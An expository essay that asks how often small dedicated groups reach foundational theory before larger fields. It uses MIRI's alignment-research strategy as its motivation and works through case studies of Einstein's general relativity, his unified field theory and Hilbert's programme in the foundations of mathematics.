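# How often small dedicated groups reach foundational theory before a larger field

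## The claim, and how a base rate for it is counted

Capabilities research makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems more able. Alignment research, which has always had far fewer people, tries to make those systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Some people planning alignment research have hoped that a small group, chosen for talent and devoted to one problem, could work out the theory that a safe AI needs before much larger organisations build a dangerous one. This hope rests partly on a reading of the history of science in which a handful of people sometimes reach the basic theory of a subject before everyone else. One can try to count how often this has happened.

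The best-known version of the plan came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. Its people set out their reasons most fully between 2011 and 2013.

### The strategy as its advocates stated it

In June 2011 MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated the economist Robin Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to come from what he called a "brain in a box in a basement". He thought a programming team much like those of the day would gain a few deep insights, combine them with published ones, and build a system able to reprogram itself. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, which the blogger Chris Hallquist typed up, Yudkowsky guesses that about ten insights are still missing, "definitely not one, not a thousand, probably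 not a hundred either". He presented the figure as an intuition. He counted Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic reasoning as one insight and asked how many more of that size cognitive science seemed to lack. The number matters because a dozen people can reasonably hope to find ten ideas, but not a thousand.

In the transcript *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, an audience member asked whether government secrecy might concentrate AI technology in one place. Yudkowsky replied that governments did not worry him much, because AI was not a matter of "throw warm bodies at the problem". He contrasted it with building a star, which everyone understands is hard because someone has to collect an enormous amount of hydrogen. Building a mind feels hard because nobody knows how to do it, but he said that feeling could come from confusion alone, and the answer might be fairly simple once the confusion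 lifts. He thought such a problem needed bright researchers working together with no obligation to show a funder progress every two years. He later added that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers but not the amount of progress.

Hanson, who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, disagreed. He said that innovation comes from "lots of little things accumulating together", with a few good ideas and then many details to get right. He argued that teams that trade small improvements all get better, so a team working alone needs some other very large advantage to compensate. Yudkowsky gave a partial answer when he said, to laughter, that the Singularity Institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. A small group can read the whole field's journals while the field learns nothing from the group. But that helps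 only if the missing pieces are few and large, which was the point in dispute.

Yudkowsky wrote down the argument about numbers two years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He wrote that human science seems to gain more from time than from population, and that "an extra decade seems much more valuable than adding warm bodies". He doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists had grown vastly. He also cited a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team". More than fifty thousand people took part at least once, and about five thousand voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest individual members would have, but Kasparov still won, after four months and sixty-two moves. In a footnote, Yudkowsky conceded that Kasparov had been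 reading the team's discussion forum, which weakens the example a good deal.

Yudkowsky listed several possible reasons why extra scientists might add so little, and they have very different consequences for a small group. Problems may get harder about as fast as fields hire, in which case a small group faces the same problems with fewer people and has no advantage. Progress may instead be limited by serial work, steps that must follow one another and that extra people cannot shorten. Then a group that starts early can keep its lead over a much larger rival, but it cannot speed up the work either, so a group that starts late cannot catch up. Or the cause may be human institutions. Yudkowsky wondered why a ten-person startup often seems about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand, and suggested that any organisation has room for only one to five "heroes". A well-run small group could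 escape that problem. He found the institutional explanations most plausible, but said the sociology of science was not really his field. He was also writing about how well an AI would scale when copied onto more hardware, so the passage supports the small-group plan only by extension.

Yudkowsky made the connection himself in a 2013 comment on the post *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*. He wrote that nobody else appeared to be doing MIRI's kind of work and that the task was probably "highly serial".

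By then MIRI had reorganised itself around the idea. According to *2013 in Review*, MIRI decided in early 2013 that it had done enough outreach and turned to research on Friendly AI, the older name for a highly capable AI whose goals are good for people. It wanted to create a new research field as well as a new institute. In *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013), it hoped that the philosophical problems would in time become mathematical ones, and cited four precedents, each a success by one or two people: Andrei Kolmogorov on complexity, Ray Solomonoff on induction, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern on rational choice, and Claude Shannon on information.

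Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, described the race more openly in comments on Hallquist's *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* (2013). He suspected that the easiest way to reach human-level AI was to add people and computing power until a "Kludge AI" stumbled into improving itself. He thought Google, the US National Security Agency or China might well manage this with the computers and researchers of 35 years later, and that the product would very probably not be friendly. But he also thought insight might get there sooner. First-rate philosophical ability was extremely rare and the big organisations were not looking for it, so MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and their friends could perhaps collect "a surprisingly large share of the best mathematician-philosophers" and finish first. One reader asked why MIRI would be better than IBM at finding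 such people, given how hard philosophical skill is to measure.

In the same thread, Muehlhauser doubted that MIRI would build most of a Friendly AI itself in the most likely good outcome. He wanted the research to exist when someone needed it, and he expected technical problems to attract very able young people. The plan therefore has a strong form and a weaker form, both of which require the theory to arrive in time. In the strong form the group builds the safe system, and in the weaker form it supplies theory that a larger group then uses.

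### Lone genius bias

Hallquist's essay, under which Muehlhauser was writing, is the most direct objection from that period. Hallquist was puzzled that anyone expected a small organisation to beat Google or the US Department of Defense. He suggested that people suffer from a "lone genius bias", a tendency to credit individuals with progress that many people made. He noted that some people believe Albert Einstein invented the atomic bomb. Einstein published the equivalence of mass and energy in 1905, but the bomb also required much more basic science and then the Manhattan Project, which involved more than 100,000 people. Thomas Edison, likewise, had a whole laboratory working for him at Menlo Park.

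Hallquist's more systematic evidence comes from trends in prizes and authorship. Nobel committees can split a prize among up to three people, and they have split prizes more and more often since 1901. The 2013 physics prize for the Higgs boson went to two theorists and left out the many experimenters who had found the particle. Single-author scientific papers have nearly vanished. He took this to mean that problems are getting harder and that big groups increasingly solve them.

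The evidence against lone geniuses is good, but the evidence against small groups is rather weak. Three laureates are still a small number, and they need not have worked together. *The Science of Collaboration* reports that 90 percent of science and engineering publications have multiple authors, but that figure includes pairs such as James Watson and Francis Crick. A paper with five authors normally comes from a group that Yudkowsky would have called small. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) attributes a distinctive role to small teams. The Manhattan Project shows how many people it took to build a device from existing physics, but not how many it takes to discover the physics.

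Hallquist accepted Yudkowsky's point that research gains more from time than from headcount, and doubted only that it scales as "ludicrously" badly with headcount as Yudkowsky thought. Muehlhauser agreed with much of the criticism and added references on multiple discovery, in which two or more people or groups independently find the same result at about the same time. Where multiple discovery is common, picking the right people affects who gets the credit more than when the discovery is made.

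### Four tests for a success

Much of this argument went on without a definition of success, and the famous examples count as successes in different senses. Here, foundational theory means a set of concepts and results on which later work in a subject builds, as distinct from a single product or measurement. A small dedicated group is anything from one person to a few dozen who share one research goal and organise their work around it for years. A field is everyone working on a subject, at any institution, with or without a common plan. A group's lead is the time between when it reached a result and when someone else did, or probably would have.

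A case counts in favour of the small-group strategy when it meets four conditions:

1. The group was small and dedicated.
2. A larger effort had the same goal or a rival one.
3. The result was foundational.
4. The lead mattered: having the result earlier changed what other people could do, or did.

Gregor Mendel's case shows why the list needs all four items. Working effectively alone, he published the rules of heredity in 1866, and few results are more foundational. But no larger group was looking for those rules, and biologists ignored his paper until Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns rediscovered the rules three decades later, so his enormous lead made almost no difference. An alignment theory would make as little difference if it went unread while other people built the dangerous system.

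The requirement of a larger effort excludes many celebrated cases. Being first is easier without competitors, and the alignment plan concerns a group that has them. A larger effort counts even if it pursues a rival goal, because capabilities researchers are mostly not looking for alignment theory but threaten to reach something else first. The condition on the lead is the hardest to apply because it depends on what would have happened without the group. If others made the same discovery independently, that settles the question fairly well. Otherwise one has to judge how close the nearest competitor was, and historians disagree about that.

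### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of comparable past attempts that succeeded, used as a starting estimate for a new attempt. The attempts judged comparable form the reference class. The outside view estimates from the record of similar cases, and the inside view estimates from the details of the current case. Yudkowsky explains the difference with Christmas shopping. People who picture where and how they will shop predict finishing dates that are far too early, and the more detail they picture, the worse the estimate becomes. Asking when they finished last year works better. People who plan a project are often too optimistic in the same way, and outsiders who know similar projects make better estimates.

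Yudkowsky also objected that everyone who takes the outside view seems to choose a different reference class. For the arrival of machine intelligence, Hanson chose the great economic transitions, such as farming and industry, the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose the steady improvement of computer chips, and an online commenter chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", with a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky compared the resulting conversations to someone saying "I'm taking my reference class and going home". He thought the outside view was reliable when the new case resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble each other, and much less reliable when the new case involves a different causal process.

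*Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (Wei Dai, 2013) applies the outside view to MIRI's own plans. Dai observed that designing a Friendly AI means settling a number of philosophical questions for good, and that philosophers have fully settled almost none. On that record a small team should expect to fail, and he worried most that it would fail without noticing. Yudkowsky replied that he did not put past philosophers in his reference class, because they approached problems in ways he would never consider. He made an exception for Gary Drescher, who he thought had solved the problem of free will the same way he had. Yudkowsky said he would have been nervous if Drescher had then spent decades on one of the remaining problems, using similar methods, and made no progress.

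That answer is coherent, but a reference class with one member has no usable rate, so anyone who shrinks it that far is back to the inside view, relying on his own opinion of his methods. Muehlhauser, whom Wei Dai quotes, made a more workable suggestion, which is to take several reference classes, weight them by relevance, and then adjust for what is special about the case. For a small group seeking alignment theory, the candidates include attempts to found a branch of physics or mathematics, attempts to solve philosophical problems, and earlier AI projects. These have more in common with one another than the inventions of farming and the microchip do, since they all involve people trying to understand something, with rivals, limited money and a chance of being wrong.

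### Why a list of famous groups gives no rate

Gwern Branwen's page *The Effectiveness of Unreasonable Small Groups* gathers dozens of cases in which tightly knit groups had surprisingly large effects. They include the mathematicians who met at a café in Lwów, Douglas Engelbart's demonstration of interactive computing, the Bloomsbury Group of writers and artists, and the players who transformed competitive Tetris. The list is useful for studying how such groups work, but calculating a success rate would also require counting similar groups that spent years on their ideas and left no record of any results. MIRI's list of Kolmogorov, Solomonoff, von Neumann, Morgenstern and Shannon also leaves out the failures.

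This distortion is usually called survivorship bias, and it can be large. Suppose that 1,000 small groups and 10 large efforts set out to find foundational theories over some period, and that together they make 12 breakthroughs.

| Invented example | Attempts | Breakthroughs | Share of all breakthroughs | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups | 1,000 | 9 | 75% | 0.9% |
| Large efforts | 10 | 3 | 25% | 30% |

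A historian who looks back at the 12 breakthroughs will find that small groups made 9 of them, and may well conclude that small groups are how foundational science gets done. The historian has measured P(small group | breakthrough), the chance that a small group was responsible given that a breakthrough occurred, which is 9/12. A founder deciding whether to start a small group needs P(breakthrough | small group), the chance that a small group will make a breakthrough. Of 1,000 small groups, 991 will fail, so that chance is 9/1,000. It is much lower because there are far more small groups than breakthroughs. Calculating it requires a count of the groups that failed, which further study of the 12 breakthroughs can't provide.

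Small groups can still be the better investment in this example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small group has 10 members and a large effort has 1,000. Each row of the table then employs 10,000 people, and the small groups produce three times as many breakthroughs for the same labour. A funder able to pay for hundreds of small groups should prefer them. But a plan that relies on one particular group still has a 0.9 percent chance of success, unless there is some way to tell beforehand that the group is among the nine that succeed. Yudkowsky's remark about startups and corporations is about output per person, whereas the hope that MIRI and its friends would finish first depends on the odds of a single attempt.

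Real attempts are much harder to count than invented ones. A group that fails usually dissolves and leaves a few papers that nobody cites. It is also unclear which groups to include. The rate falls close to zero if every doctoral student with a grand ambition counts as a dedicated group of one, and rises if only groups of already famous people qualify. Successes can go missing too. The astrophysicist Avi Loeb, in Scientific American's *The Empty Half of the Glass May Also Be Full*, argues that for every neglected idea that barely won through, as Mendel's did, there must have been many whose value nobody ever recognised. Those ideas should count as successes when the question is whether small groups can find the truth, but as failures for a group trying to affect a race, because nobody used the result.

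The cases below come from physics, mathematics, biology, cryptography and AI, and deliberately include different kinds of success and failure. Several are famous and therefore unrepresentative, so the proportion of cases that pass the four tests is not a base rate. The cases are detailed enough to show how large the group was, who else was trying, and how long the group's lead lasted.

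## Einstein: general relativity and the unified field theory

Albert Einstein worked on general relativity, his theory of gravity, from 1907 to 1915. He spent most of his last thirty years looking for a unified field theory of gravity and electromagnetism, and died in 1955 without finding one. He led both programmes with a few collaborators and was at least as persistent in the second, so comparing them holds talent and dedication roughly constant.

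### From free fall to curved space-time

In special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, nothing can travel faster than light. In Newton's theory the Sun's pull reaches a planet instantly, so physicists had to change one theory or the other. Todorov notes in *Einstein and Hilbert* that the mathematician Henri Poincaré had already stated this problem in 1904.

Einstein began working toward general relativity in 1907, at the patent office in Bern, when he realized that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. A stone they release floats alongside them, because everything falls at the same rate. Someone in an accelerating rocket, by contrast, feels pressed to the floor as if by gravity. According to Einstein's equivalence principle, gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small enough region. A ray of light crossing the rocket's cabin follows a curved path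 as seen from inside, so gravity should bend light too. Einstein also worked out that gravity reddens light, and that Christmas he told a friend he hoped to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. He then left the subject for more than three years and worked mainly on quantum theory.

By 1912 Einstein had concluded that a falling body follows the straightest available path through curved space-time, much as an aircraft on the shortest route follows the curve of the Earth. Describing the curvature takes ten numbers at every point, together called the metric tensor, which convert differences in coordinates into real distances and times. Einstein had skipped most of his mathematics lectures as a student and did not know how to work with the metric tensor, so he asked Marcel Grossmann, a former classmate who was now a professor of geometry in Zurich. According to Weinstein (2023), in *Was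 Einstein a Lone Genius?*, Grossmann came back the next day with the answer, which was the geometry that Bernhard Riemann and his successors had developed in the nineteenth century.

Einstein and Grossmann still needed field equations, which determine how much curvature a given amount of matter produces. Einstein wanted equations that reduced to Newton's law where gravity is weak, conserved energy and momentum, and kept the same form in every coordinate system, a property called general covariance. In the winter of 1912–13 he wrote nearly the right equations in a notebook, then dropped them because they seemed to fail the physical requirements. Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, judges that he missed the final theory "within a hair's breadth" and that his difficulties delayed him by about three years. In June 1913 he and Grossmann published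 a substitute, which historians call the *Entwurf* (draft) theory. Its equations kept their form only in a restricted set of coordinate systems.

### Mercury and the four papers of November 1915

The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains about 530 arcseconds of this motion per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), but astronomers had measured 45 more, give or take 5. In June 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso, an engineer, calculated how much the *Entwurf* theory would add. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, reconstruct the work from about fifty pages of scratch paper that Besso's family kept. The first answer was 1,821 arcseconds, more than three times the planet's entire motion, and Einstein wrote "independently checked" beside it. They had used a mass for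 the Sun that was ten times too large, and because the formula squares the mass, their result was a hundred times larger than the correct figure of 18 arcseconds.

Einstein kept quiet about the 18 arcseconds and went on with the theory. Janssen and Renn call this rational, since a theory that explains part of a discrepancy is disappointing but not refuted. Still, the best available test did not lead him to correct the theory in 1913. Besso's warning that August could have. He told Einstein that the equations failed in a rotating frame of reference, such as a merry-go-round, where Einstein needed the outward force to count as a kind of gravity. Einstein ignored the warning for two years. In September 1915 he repeated the check and found that Besso was right, and in October he found a mistake in his proof that the *Entwurf* equations were the only possible ones.

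He then sent the Prussian Academy four short papers on consecutive Thursdays, a sequence that Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, follow closely. On 4 November he went back to the equations he had rejected in the notebook. A week later he made them generally covariant, at the price of assuming that all matter consists of electromagnetic fields. On 18 November he applied them to Mercury and got 43 arcseconds. On 25 November he replaced the assumption about matter with an extra term, which gave the final equations:

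R_μν = κ (T_μν − ½ g_μν T)

The left side is a measure of curvature. On the right, T_μν is the density and flow of energy and momentum, g_μν is the metric tensor, and κ is a constant proportional to Newton's gravitational constant. T, a single number formed from T_μν, appears in the term Einstein added last. Adding that term did not change the Mercury result, because the result concerns the empty space around the Sun, where the right side is zero with or without the term.

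Einstein had worked so fast partly because he was reusing the method he and Besso had used in 1913, although he did not mention Besso in the paper. Writing in *Nature*, Janssen and Renn (2015) credit several other helpers, including the astronomer Erwin Freundlich, who supplied data on Mercury, and the young physicist Adriaan Fokker. Weinstein agrees that such people mattered but attributes the basic framework mainly to Einstein. On either account, the group was very small and loose, and only Einstein worked on the problem throughout.

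### How close the rivals came

The competition was small as well. Max Abraham, a German physicist in Milan, proposed a theory of gravity in 1912 and quarrelled with Einstein about it in print. Gunnar Nordström, a young Finn, had a more promising theory, which kept the flat space-time of special relativity. Besso found that it predicted a shift in Mercury's orbit of 7 arcseconds in the wrong direction, and it also implied that gravity does not bend light. Einstein received Nordström in Zurich in 1913, helped him improve the theory, and compared it with his own in a lecture in Vienna, where he called for an experiment to decide between them. Freundlich travelled to Crimea to look for the bending of starlight during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned him. Arthur Eddington did not announce the bending until 1919.

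Gustav Mie, another German physicist, was trying to explain matter as a product of electromagnetic fields. His work mattered here mostly because David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of the day, took it up. Hilbert heard Einstein lecture in Göttingen in the summer of 1915 and set out to combine Mie's theory of matter with Einstein's approach to gravity. On 20 November, five days before Einstein's last paper, he presented field equations, and for decades many physicists and historians believed he had found the correct ones before Einstein.

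That view changed in 1997, when Leo Corry, Jürgen Renn and John Stachel published their study of a set of printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper, stamped 6 December 1915. Renn and Stachel (2007) give a fuller account in *Hilbert's Foundation of Physics*. The proofs contain a correct expression from which one can derive the gravitational equations, but the equations themselves do not appear on the surviving pages. The proofs also restrict the choice of coordinates, because Hilbert had accepted a mistaken argument of Einstein's from 1913 that seemed to rule out generally covariant equations. He removed the restriction before the paper appeared in March 1916, by which time he could cite Einstein's final version. Sauer (1998) concludes in *The Relativity of Discovery* that the proofs rule out any suggestion that Einstein took the last step from Hilbert.

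Someone has cut a piece out of Hilbert's proofs, however. The physicist Friedwart Winterberg argued in 2004, and again in *On The Hilbert-Einstein Priority Dispute*, that the mutilated pages therefore can't prove that Hilbert lacked the equations. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science replied in its *Short Statement in Response to Friedrich Winterberg* that the missing piece doesn't affect the difference between the theory in the proofs and the published theory. Wünsch (2005), in *New research on the discovery of the field equations*, thinks that the piece probably contained the explicit equations and that someone removed it deliberately in recent times. Sauer (2005), in *Einstein Equations and Hilbert Action*, finds it "highly implausible" that the equations were there, because the surrounding text calls for a different formula, the definition of one of Hilbert's terms. Todorov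 points out that deriving the equations from Hilbert's starting expression is a routine exercise for a graduate student today, so their absence may be weak evidence of what Hilbert could do.

Sauer's reading seems better supported, but the question matters much less than the heated dispute suggests. Even Wünsch, who gives Hilbert priority for the equations, calls general relativity Einstein's achievement. Hilbert started from Einstein's metric tensor and had just heard Einstein explain the theory for a week. If Einstein had stopped work that summer, Hilbert or a colleague would quite possibly have finished within months. But nobody else was following Einstein's route, so without his earlier work the theory could well have been delayed by many years. Hilbert also influenced Einstein. Todorov considers the pressure from Hilbert crucial to Einstein's return to general covariance, and Renn and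 Stachel argue that Einstein borrowed his 11 November assumption about matter, which helped him reach the Mercury result, from Hilbert's outlook.

General relativity is clearly a foundational theory from a small group. It is weak evidence that such a group can reach a theory before a larger field does, because hardly anyone else was working on the problem. Max Planck and Walther Nernst, who recruited Einstein to Berlin in 1913, cared mainly about what he could contribute to quantum physics.

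### The unified field theory

Einstein became strongly interested in unification from about 1919, according to *Einstein and the Kaluza-Klein particle*. He wanted one set of equations for gravity and electromagnetism, with particles such as the electron appearing as solutions. After about 1926 he also hoped the theory would provide a deterministic law underlying quantum mechanics, which gives only probabilities for many events. *Hilbert's 'World Equations' and His Vision of a Unified Science* distinguishes three approaches tried in the 1920s: changing the field equations, changing the geometry of space-time, and adding dimensions.

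Theodor Kaluza had shown how adding a dimension could unify gravity and electromagnetism. In five dimensions the metric tensor has fifteen numbers at each point instead of ten. Ten describe gravity as before, four can describe electromagnetism, and one is left over. Einstein returned to this idea several times, with his assistants Jakob Grommer in the 1920s and Peter Bergmann and Valentin Bargmann around 1940, but he could not find the particle solutions he needed. In 1943 he and Wolfgang Pauli, a long-standing critic of the programme, argued that none could exist in the version where nothing varies along the fifth dimension.

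Between 1928 and 1931 Einstein tried a geometry called distant parallelism, which defines whether two arrows at widely separated points are parallel. It has sixteen numbers at each point. Ten describe gravity, and the other six match the six components of the electric and magnetic fields. Another assistant, Walther Mayer, co-wrote several of the papers, according to the bibliography of *Field equations in teleparallel spacetime*. In his last decade Einstein worked with Ernst Straus and Bruria Kaufman on a metric tensor without the usual symmetry, which also has sixteen numbers.

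It was fairly easy to find a geometry with spare numbers to describe electromagnetism, but hard to choose among the several that had them, and then among the possible equations for each. In 1912 Einstein had a physical reason to treat gravity as geometry. Under the equivalence principle, all bodies fall the same way, so their paths can be explained by space-time rather than by the bodies themselves. There is no such reason for electricity, because a proton and an electron in the same electric field accelerate in opposite directions.

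Einstein also had existing mathematics to draw on in his search for a unified field theory. *Unified field theories and Einstein* recounts that the mathematician Élie Cartan told him that distant parallelism was a special case of a geometry Cartan had published in 1922. Existing mathematics had helped Einstein with general relativity in 1912 because he already knew what he wanted it to express.

Einstein's search for a unified field theory also had no observed anomaly to guide it, as Mercury's orbit had for general relativity. The electrical attraction between a proton and an electron is about 10³⁹ times their gravitational attraction, so no laboratory could detect gravity and electromagnetism affecting each other inside an atom. Mercury's anomaly had not been enough to correct Einstein in 1913, but in 1915 it gave him a value to match, and astronomers could then look for the bending of light.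 In his work on unification, he could reject a candidate theory for internal faults, such as having no acceptable particle solutions, but he had no measurement that would confirm a good one.

Einstein had meanwhile changed his account of how he succeeded the first time. In 1954 he wrote that the equations of gravity "could only be found by a purely formal principle", meaning general covariance. Janssen and Renn consider this highly misleading and think it served mainly to justify his approach to unification. They concede that the surviving papers do not show whether physics or mathematics led him back to the right equations in 1915. But he needed both to be sure of the equations, because the mathematics ensured covariance and the physical reasoning energy conservation.

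This time a much larger community was getting results. Werner Heisenberg, Max Born, Erwin Schrödinger, Paul Dirac and others built quantum mechanics in the mid-1920s and had many measurements of atoms to check it against. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, and nuclear physicists went on to study two more forces, one that holds the nucleus together and one that causes some kinds of radioactivity. A theory of only gravity and electromagnetism would have left out both.

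Age may have contributed to Einstein's failure, since he was 36 in November 1915 and in his forties or older for nearly all of the later work, but other capable people failed too. Goenner (2014), in *On the History of Unified Field Theories. Part II*, covers about 1930 to 1965 and finds contributions of comparable importance from Schrödinger, the Czech mathematician Václav Hlavatý and several French groups. None of them produced a theory that physicists adopted.

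### Premature or misconceived

Some writers defend the programme. *Reason and Method in Einstein's Relativity* (2018) treats it as the high point of Einstein's work and argues that his failure does not mean unification has failed for good. Later physics gives this view some support. In the 1960s theorists joined electromagnetism to the weak nuclear force, and in 1983 experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the particles that the combined theory required. String theorists have revived Kaluza's extra dimensions. On this reading, Einstein started too early, before anyone knew which forces there were to unify.

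That is persuasive about the general aim but much less so about the theory he was looking for. The unification that worked was a quantum theory, involved a force that nobody had identified when he began, and left gravity out. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that, under quite weak assumptions, no theory of local causes can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics, and experiments have since agreed with quantum mechanics. A classical field theory of the kind Einstein wanted is a theory of local causes, so his target very probably did not exist in the form he sought. Shortly before his death he wrote that he had overcome the difficulty of choosing the field laws "only in the last few months". Yet *Unified field theories and Einstein* quotes a later author, Narlikar, as saying that Einstein admitted in his last paper on the subject that the concept of a field might be inadequate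 for the theory he was seeking.

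## Hilbert's programme for the foundations of mathematics

David Hilbert, who had come close to Einstein's equations of gravity in 1915, spent much of the 1920s trying to prove that mathematics is free of contradictions. His aim, quoted in Zach's *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, was to "dispose of the foundational questions in mathematics as such once and for all". A small group around him at the University of Göttingen worked on this for about ten years. Then Kurt Gödel, a 24-year-old logician in Vienna, published two theorems that convinced nearly everyone that Hilbert's goal was impossible. Einstein's defenders can still say that he started too early, but this is harder to argue for Hilbert because mathematicians can sometimes prove that a goal is out of reach. The group's questions also led to the modern theory of computation, so any verdict on the programme depends on how much weight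 one gives to by-products.

### The contradiction in Frege's system

In the 1890s the German logician Gottlob Frege set out to derive arithmetic from logic alone. One of his axioms, Basic Law V, is that two concepts have the same extension exactly when the same things fall under both. A concept's extension is the collection of things that fall under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell’s Paradox* shows how this seemingly harmless axiom implies the much riskier principle that, for any property one can state, there is a set of exactly the things that have it.

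Bertrand Russell found in 1901 that this principle leads to a contradiction. The set of all teacups is not a teacup, so it is not a member of itself. The set of everything that is not a teacup is also not a teacup, so it is a member of itself. Russell considered the set R of all sets that are not members of themselves. If R is a member of itself, it fails the condition for belonging to R, so it is not a member. If R is not a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is a member.

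A single contradiction ruins a whole system, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including 2 + 2 = 5. Russell wrote to Frege about a contradiction in Frege's system on 16 June 1902, when the second volume of Frege's treatise was already in press. Frege replied with "the greatest surprise and, I would almost say, consternation", as quoted in MacTutor's *16th June*, and hastily wrote an appendix about the problem.

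Paulson (2024), in *Russell's Paradox*, disputes the popular version of this story, in which the paradox refuted the whole idea of reducing mathematics to logic. Russell himself carried on with that idea, and with Alfred North Whitehead he published *Principia Mathematica* (1910–13), which avoids the paradox by sorting objects into levels so that no set can be a member of itself. Most mathematicians had no use for sets like R, but the paradox showed that an able logician could spend years on a system without noticing that it was inconsistent.

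### What Hilbert wanted to prove

In his 1900 list of 23 problems, Hilbert asked for a proof that arithmetic is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Mathematicians usually proved a theory consistent by interpreting it in another one. Geometry, for example, is consistent if the theory of real numbers is, because one can treat each point as a pair of coordinates. There seemed to be no more basic theory in which to interpret arithmetic, so Hilbert wanted a direct proof. He sketched one in 1904, but Henri Poincaré objected that it relied on the kind of reasoning it was supposed to justify. Hilbert then worked on other mathematics and physics before returning to the problem in 1917.

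By then he had a rival. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer held that nobody may treat an infinite collection as a finished whole, and he rejected many standard proofs on that ground. When Hermann Weyl, one of Hilbert's best former students, took Brouwer's side, Hilbert answered with three talks in Hamburg in the summer of 1921. His plan had two parts:

1. Write all of mathematics as a formal system, with axioms and rules so exact that a proof becomes a string of symbols that anyone can check mechanically.
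2. Prove, using only methods that no critic could doubt, that no such string ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

Hilbert called these safe methods finitary. They deal with objects one can survey completely, such as rows of strokes. To see that 2 + 3 = 3 + 2, one puts || beside |||, then ||| beside ||, and compares the results. For a given prime p, finitary mathematicians may say that there is another prime between p + 1 and p! + 1 (p! is the product of all whole numbers up to p), because one could test each number in that range. They may not say that a number with some property exists without setting a limit on the search. Kripke points out in *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program* (2021) that these restrictions were tighter than Brouwer's.

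Hilbert's plan relied on the fact that a proof about infinite sets is itself a finite string of symbols. He could therefore hope to justify reasoning about the infinite using only finitary methods, which avoid such reasoning. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* explains, he gave examples of finitary methods but never a general definition, which later made it hard to say exactly what Gödel had refuted.

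### The group and its proofs

Paul Bernays joined Hilbert as his assistant in 1917, and Wilhelm Ackermann wrote his dissertation on the programme in 1924. Kripke considers both men crucial. He considers John von Neumann, who visited Göttingen in his early twenties, helpful but less central. Heinrich Behmann, Moses Schönfinkel and the young French mathematician Jacques Herbrand also contributed.

The group's main method eliminated the phrase "there is". In place of "there is a number with property A", Hilbert wrote "e has property A", where e stands for some number with that property if one exists, and for any number otherwise. The only extra axiom he needed was that if a number t has property A, then so does e.

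Suppose a claimed derivation of 0 = 1 contains one such e, for the property "x² = 49". The method first replaces e by 0 everywhere. If the derivation used the axiom with t = 7, that line now reads "if 7² = 49, then 0² = 49", which is false. Replacing e by 7 instead makes the line true. All the axioms in the derivation are then true statements about particular numbers, and simple logic cannot derive 0 = 1 from them. With many such terms, some nested inside others, correcting one value can make another wrong, so the group had to prove that the corrections always end.

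Hilbert and his collaborators had some clear successes. In 1918 Bernays proved that the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if" are complete, meaning they yield every formula that is true whether its parts are true or false. The group also isolated first-order logic, which adds "for every" and "there is" and is still logicians' standard system. Their consistency proofs went less well. Ackermann's 1924 proof for a version of analysis (the theory of real numbers) contained an error. Von Neumann gave a correct proof in 1925, but only for a system without mathematical induction, the rule that a property belongs to all whole numbers if 0 has it and if, whenever a number has it, the next number does too. Ackermann then devised a new procedure, which he and Bernays believed worked for all of elementary arithmetic.

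In 1928 Hilbert told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna that the work on arithmetic was finished and that analysis needed only one more "elementary finiteness theorem". Kripke suggests that Hilbert's group was confident because privately they never doubted that the axioms of arithmetic were true. If the axioms are true, suitable values for the terms must exist, so finding them seemed to be a matter of technical work. Wei Dai's worry about MIRI, that a small team might fail without noticing, describes Göttingen in 1928 fairly well, even though mathematics has the strictest standards of proof of any subject.

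### Gödel's two theorems

Gödel was trying to help. In 1930 he set out to prove the consistency of analysis using only the resources of arithmetic, and found that arithmetic cannot define which of its own statements are true. That led him to the first incompleteness theorem. It applies to any consistent formal system F that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* sets out the proof, which runs roughly as follows:

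1. Give every formula and every proof in F its own code number, by a mechanical rule. Statements about proofs then become statements about numbers.
2. Checking a proof is mechanical, so F can express "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" in ordinary arithmetic, and can verify any particular case.
3. Construct a sentence G that F proves to be equivalent to "no number is the code of a proof of G".
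4. Suppose F proves G. Then some number is the code of that proof, F can verify this, and so F also proves that G is false. That would make F inconsistent, so a consistent F does not prove G.
5. G is therefore true, since no proof of it exists in F. F cannot disprove G either, provided that F never proves that a number of some checkable kind exists when there is none.

The second theorem comes from carrying out step 4 inside F. That argument is about code numbers, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove "F is consistent", it would prove G, which step 4 rules out. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

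Neither theorem implies that some truths are beyond all proof. Adding G to F as a new axiom makes G provable, but the larger system then has an unprovable sentence of its own.

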